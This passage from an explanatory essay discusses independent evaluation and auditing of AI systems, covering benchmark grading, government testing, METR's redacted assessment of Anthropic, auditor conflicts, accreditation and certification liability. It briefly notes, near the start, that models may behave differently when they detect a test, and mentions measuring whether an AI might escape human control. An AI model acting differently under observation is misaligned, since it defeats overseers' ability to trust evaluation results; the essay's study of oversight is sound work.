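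The cars had passed a test that was independent by any ordinary definition, but the manufacturer knew exactly what the test involved. An AI buyer can do the equivalent of the road test by sending test files through an ordinary user's account, mixed in with routine work. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so any laboratory result needs to be checked against measurements in normal use.

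AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that are kept secret. It gives each system one of five grades, and the top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500 as unsafe would flag about 24, so even a perfectly safe system would miss the top grade. The consortium's members include companies that sell the systems it grades, which brings it money and technical knowledge but also gives sellers some influence over the test.

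Governments can pay for tests without charging the developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release in late 2024. The companies gave access voluntarily. The institutes mainly tested abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking and biology, which a benefits agency has little reason to ask about.

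The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring independent evaluation. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators examine models with systemic risk. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. With so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could become common. The developer also picks the evaluator, as an employer does under New York City's Local Law 144.

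### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest recent example of outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use and holding about 15 interviews.

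METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even evaluators with unusual access relied heavily on benchmark scores, and the choice of method affected the result more than the interval indicates.

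Through this access, the evaluators learned something that no outsider could have found by testing a released model. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. The evaluators calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. They suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

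A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public wording could be correct without showing readers how close the estimate was to two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

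Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, because readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

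There are reasonable arguments both for relying on evaluators' conclusions and for requiring the evidence behind them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company can't publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators with deep access can report reasoned conclusions instead. In September, Cotra (2026) had objected in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" in this field. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply and readers need the evidence itself.

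Cotra's argument is strong for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is weaker for the benefits agency, which can publish its method, definitions and error counts in full and keep only the case files private. For the harder questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with its own technical staff could then challenge the conclusion, though the public would still have to trust the regulator.

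The evaluators took no payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models and could decline individual requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety work and improving its models, before the evaluators had reached any conclusion on it. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Dependence on access can also influence an auditor much as dependence on fees does, and Bot Mutiny reports the evaluators' warning that their willingness to criticise redactions could affect their future access.

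Independent evaluators' access to AI models still depends mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. Anthropic and other companies have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The problems included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

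### Who pays, who checks the auditors and who is liable

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. In New York City, one auditor had apparently never published a failing result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

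A levy would be one way to prevent vendors from rewarding or punishing particular auditors. Each vendor would pay a fee into a common fund, and an independent office would choose the auditor and pay it from that fund. Vendors would still bear the cost. The office would itself need protection from industry lobbying, so a levy would reduce the risk of capture without removing it.

Accreditation deals with competence as well as independence. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US accounting firms' work and can punish poor audits. Such a body could rerun a few audits each year and withdraw accreditation from firms whose results can't be reproduced. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems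 and would benefit from more demand for audits, so the cost estimates need careful examination, but outside inspection would make the contributors' own work harder.

Researchers and auditors also need legal protection, because a vendor's terms of use may forbid the probing that finds serious faults or forbid testers to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for good-faith testers who follow established practice. The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar promise for some outside evaluators. A buyer can secure this protection more directly by writing a right to test and publish into the contract. If the academics testing Thomson Reuters' products had had such a right from the start, the first version of the legal research study could have included the Westlaw tool.

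A certificate can also protect the vendor too well. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers could use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. They would therefore have a strong reason to seek certification, and certifiers competing for their business would have a reason to make it easy. A safer rule would limit the defence to the version and use that the certifier tested, and would hold certifiers responsible for careless work. If the benefits agency's vendor replaced its model, for example, it could not rely on the old model's certificate.

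### Which uses justify the expense

The test was worth running because the agency handles thousands of files, a missed diagnosis can cause someone to lose their income, and a caseworker who trusts the summary may never notice the omission. Medical records, policing, child protection and hiring often share these features. In such cases the buyer should test the tool on its own material before relying on it, and should bring in an outside assessor if its managers' reputations already depend on the purchase.

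Small vendors could not afford a level 1 audit for every product, and most don't need one. A company with $500,000 in annual sales would spend most or all of a year's revenue on it. Such an audit makes more sense for the developer of an underlying model, because one audit can serve all of its customers. If 2,000 organisations rely on the same model, a $1 million audit costs $500 for each. A test on the buyer's own files is cheaper for the vendor, since the buyer supplies the files and the readers. Ten agencies with similar files could split the $94,500 and pay less than $10,000 each, although each should still mark a few dozen of its own files to check that the result applies to them.

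Routine, low-risk drafting needs no such test. The city with the lease tool could start with a small test of 100 past leases, marked by its own lawyers. If the tool got 80 right, the city could reject it, because a tool that met the 90% requirement would score that low only about once in 500 tests. If it got 93 right, its true accuracy could still be below 90%, so the city would have to mark more leases or have a lawyer check the dates.
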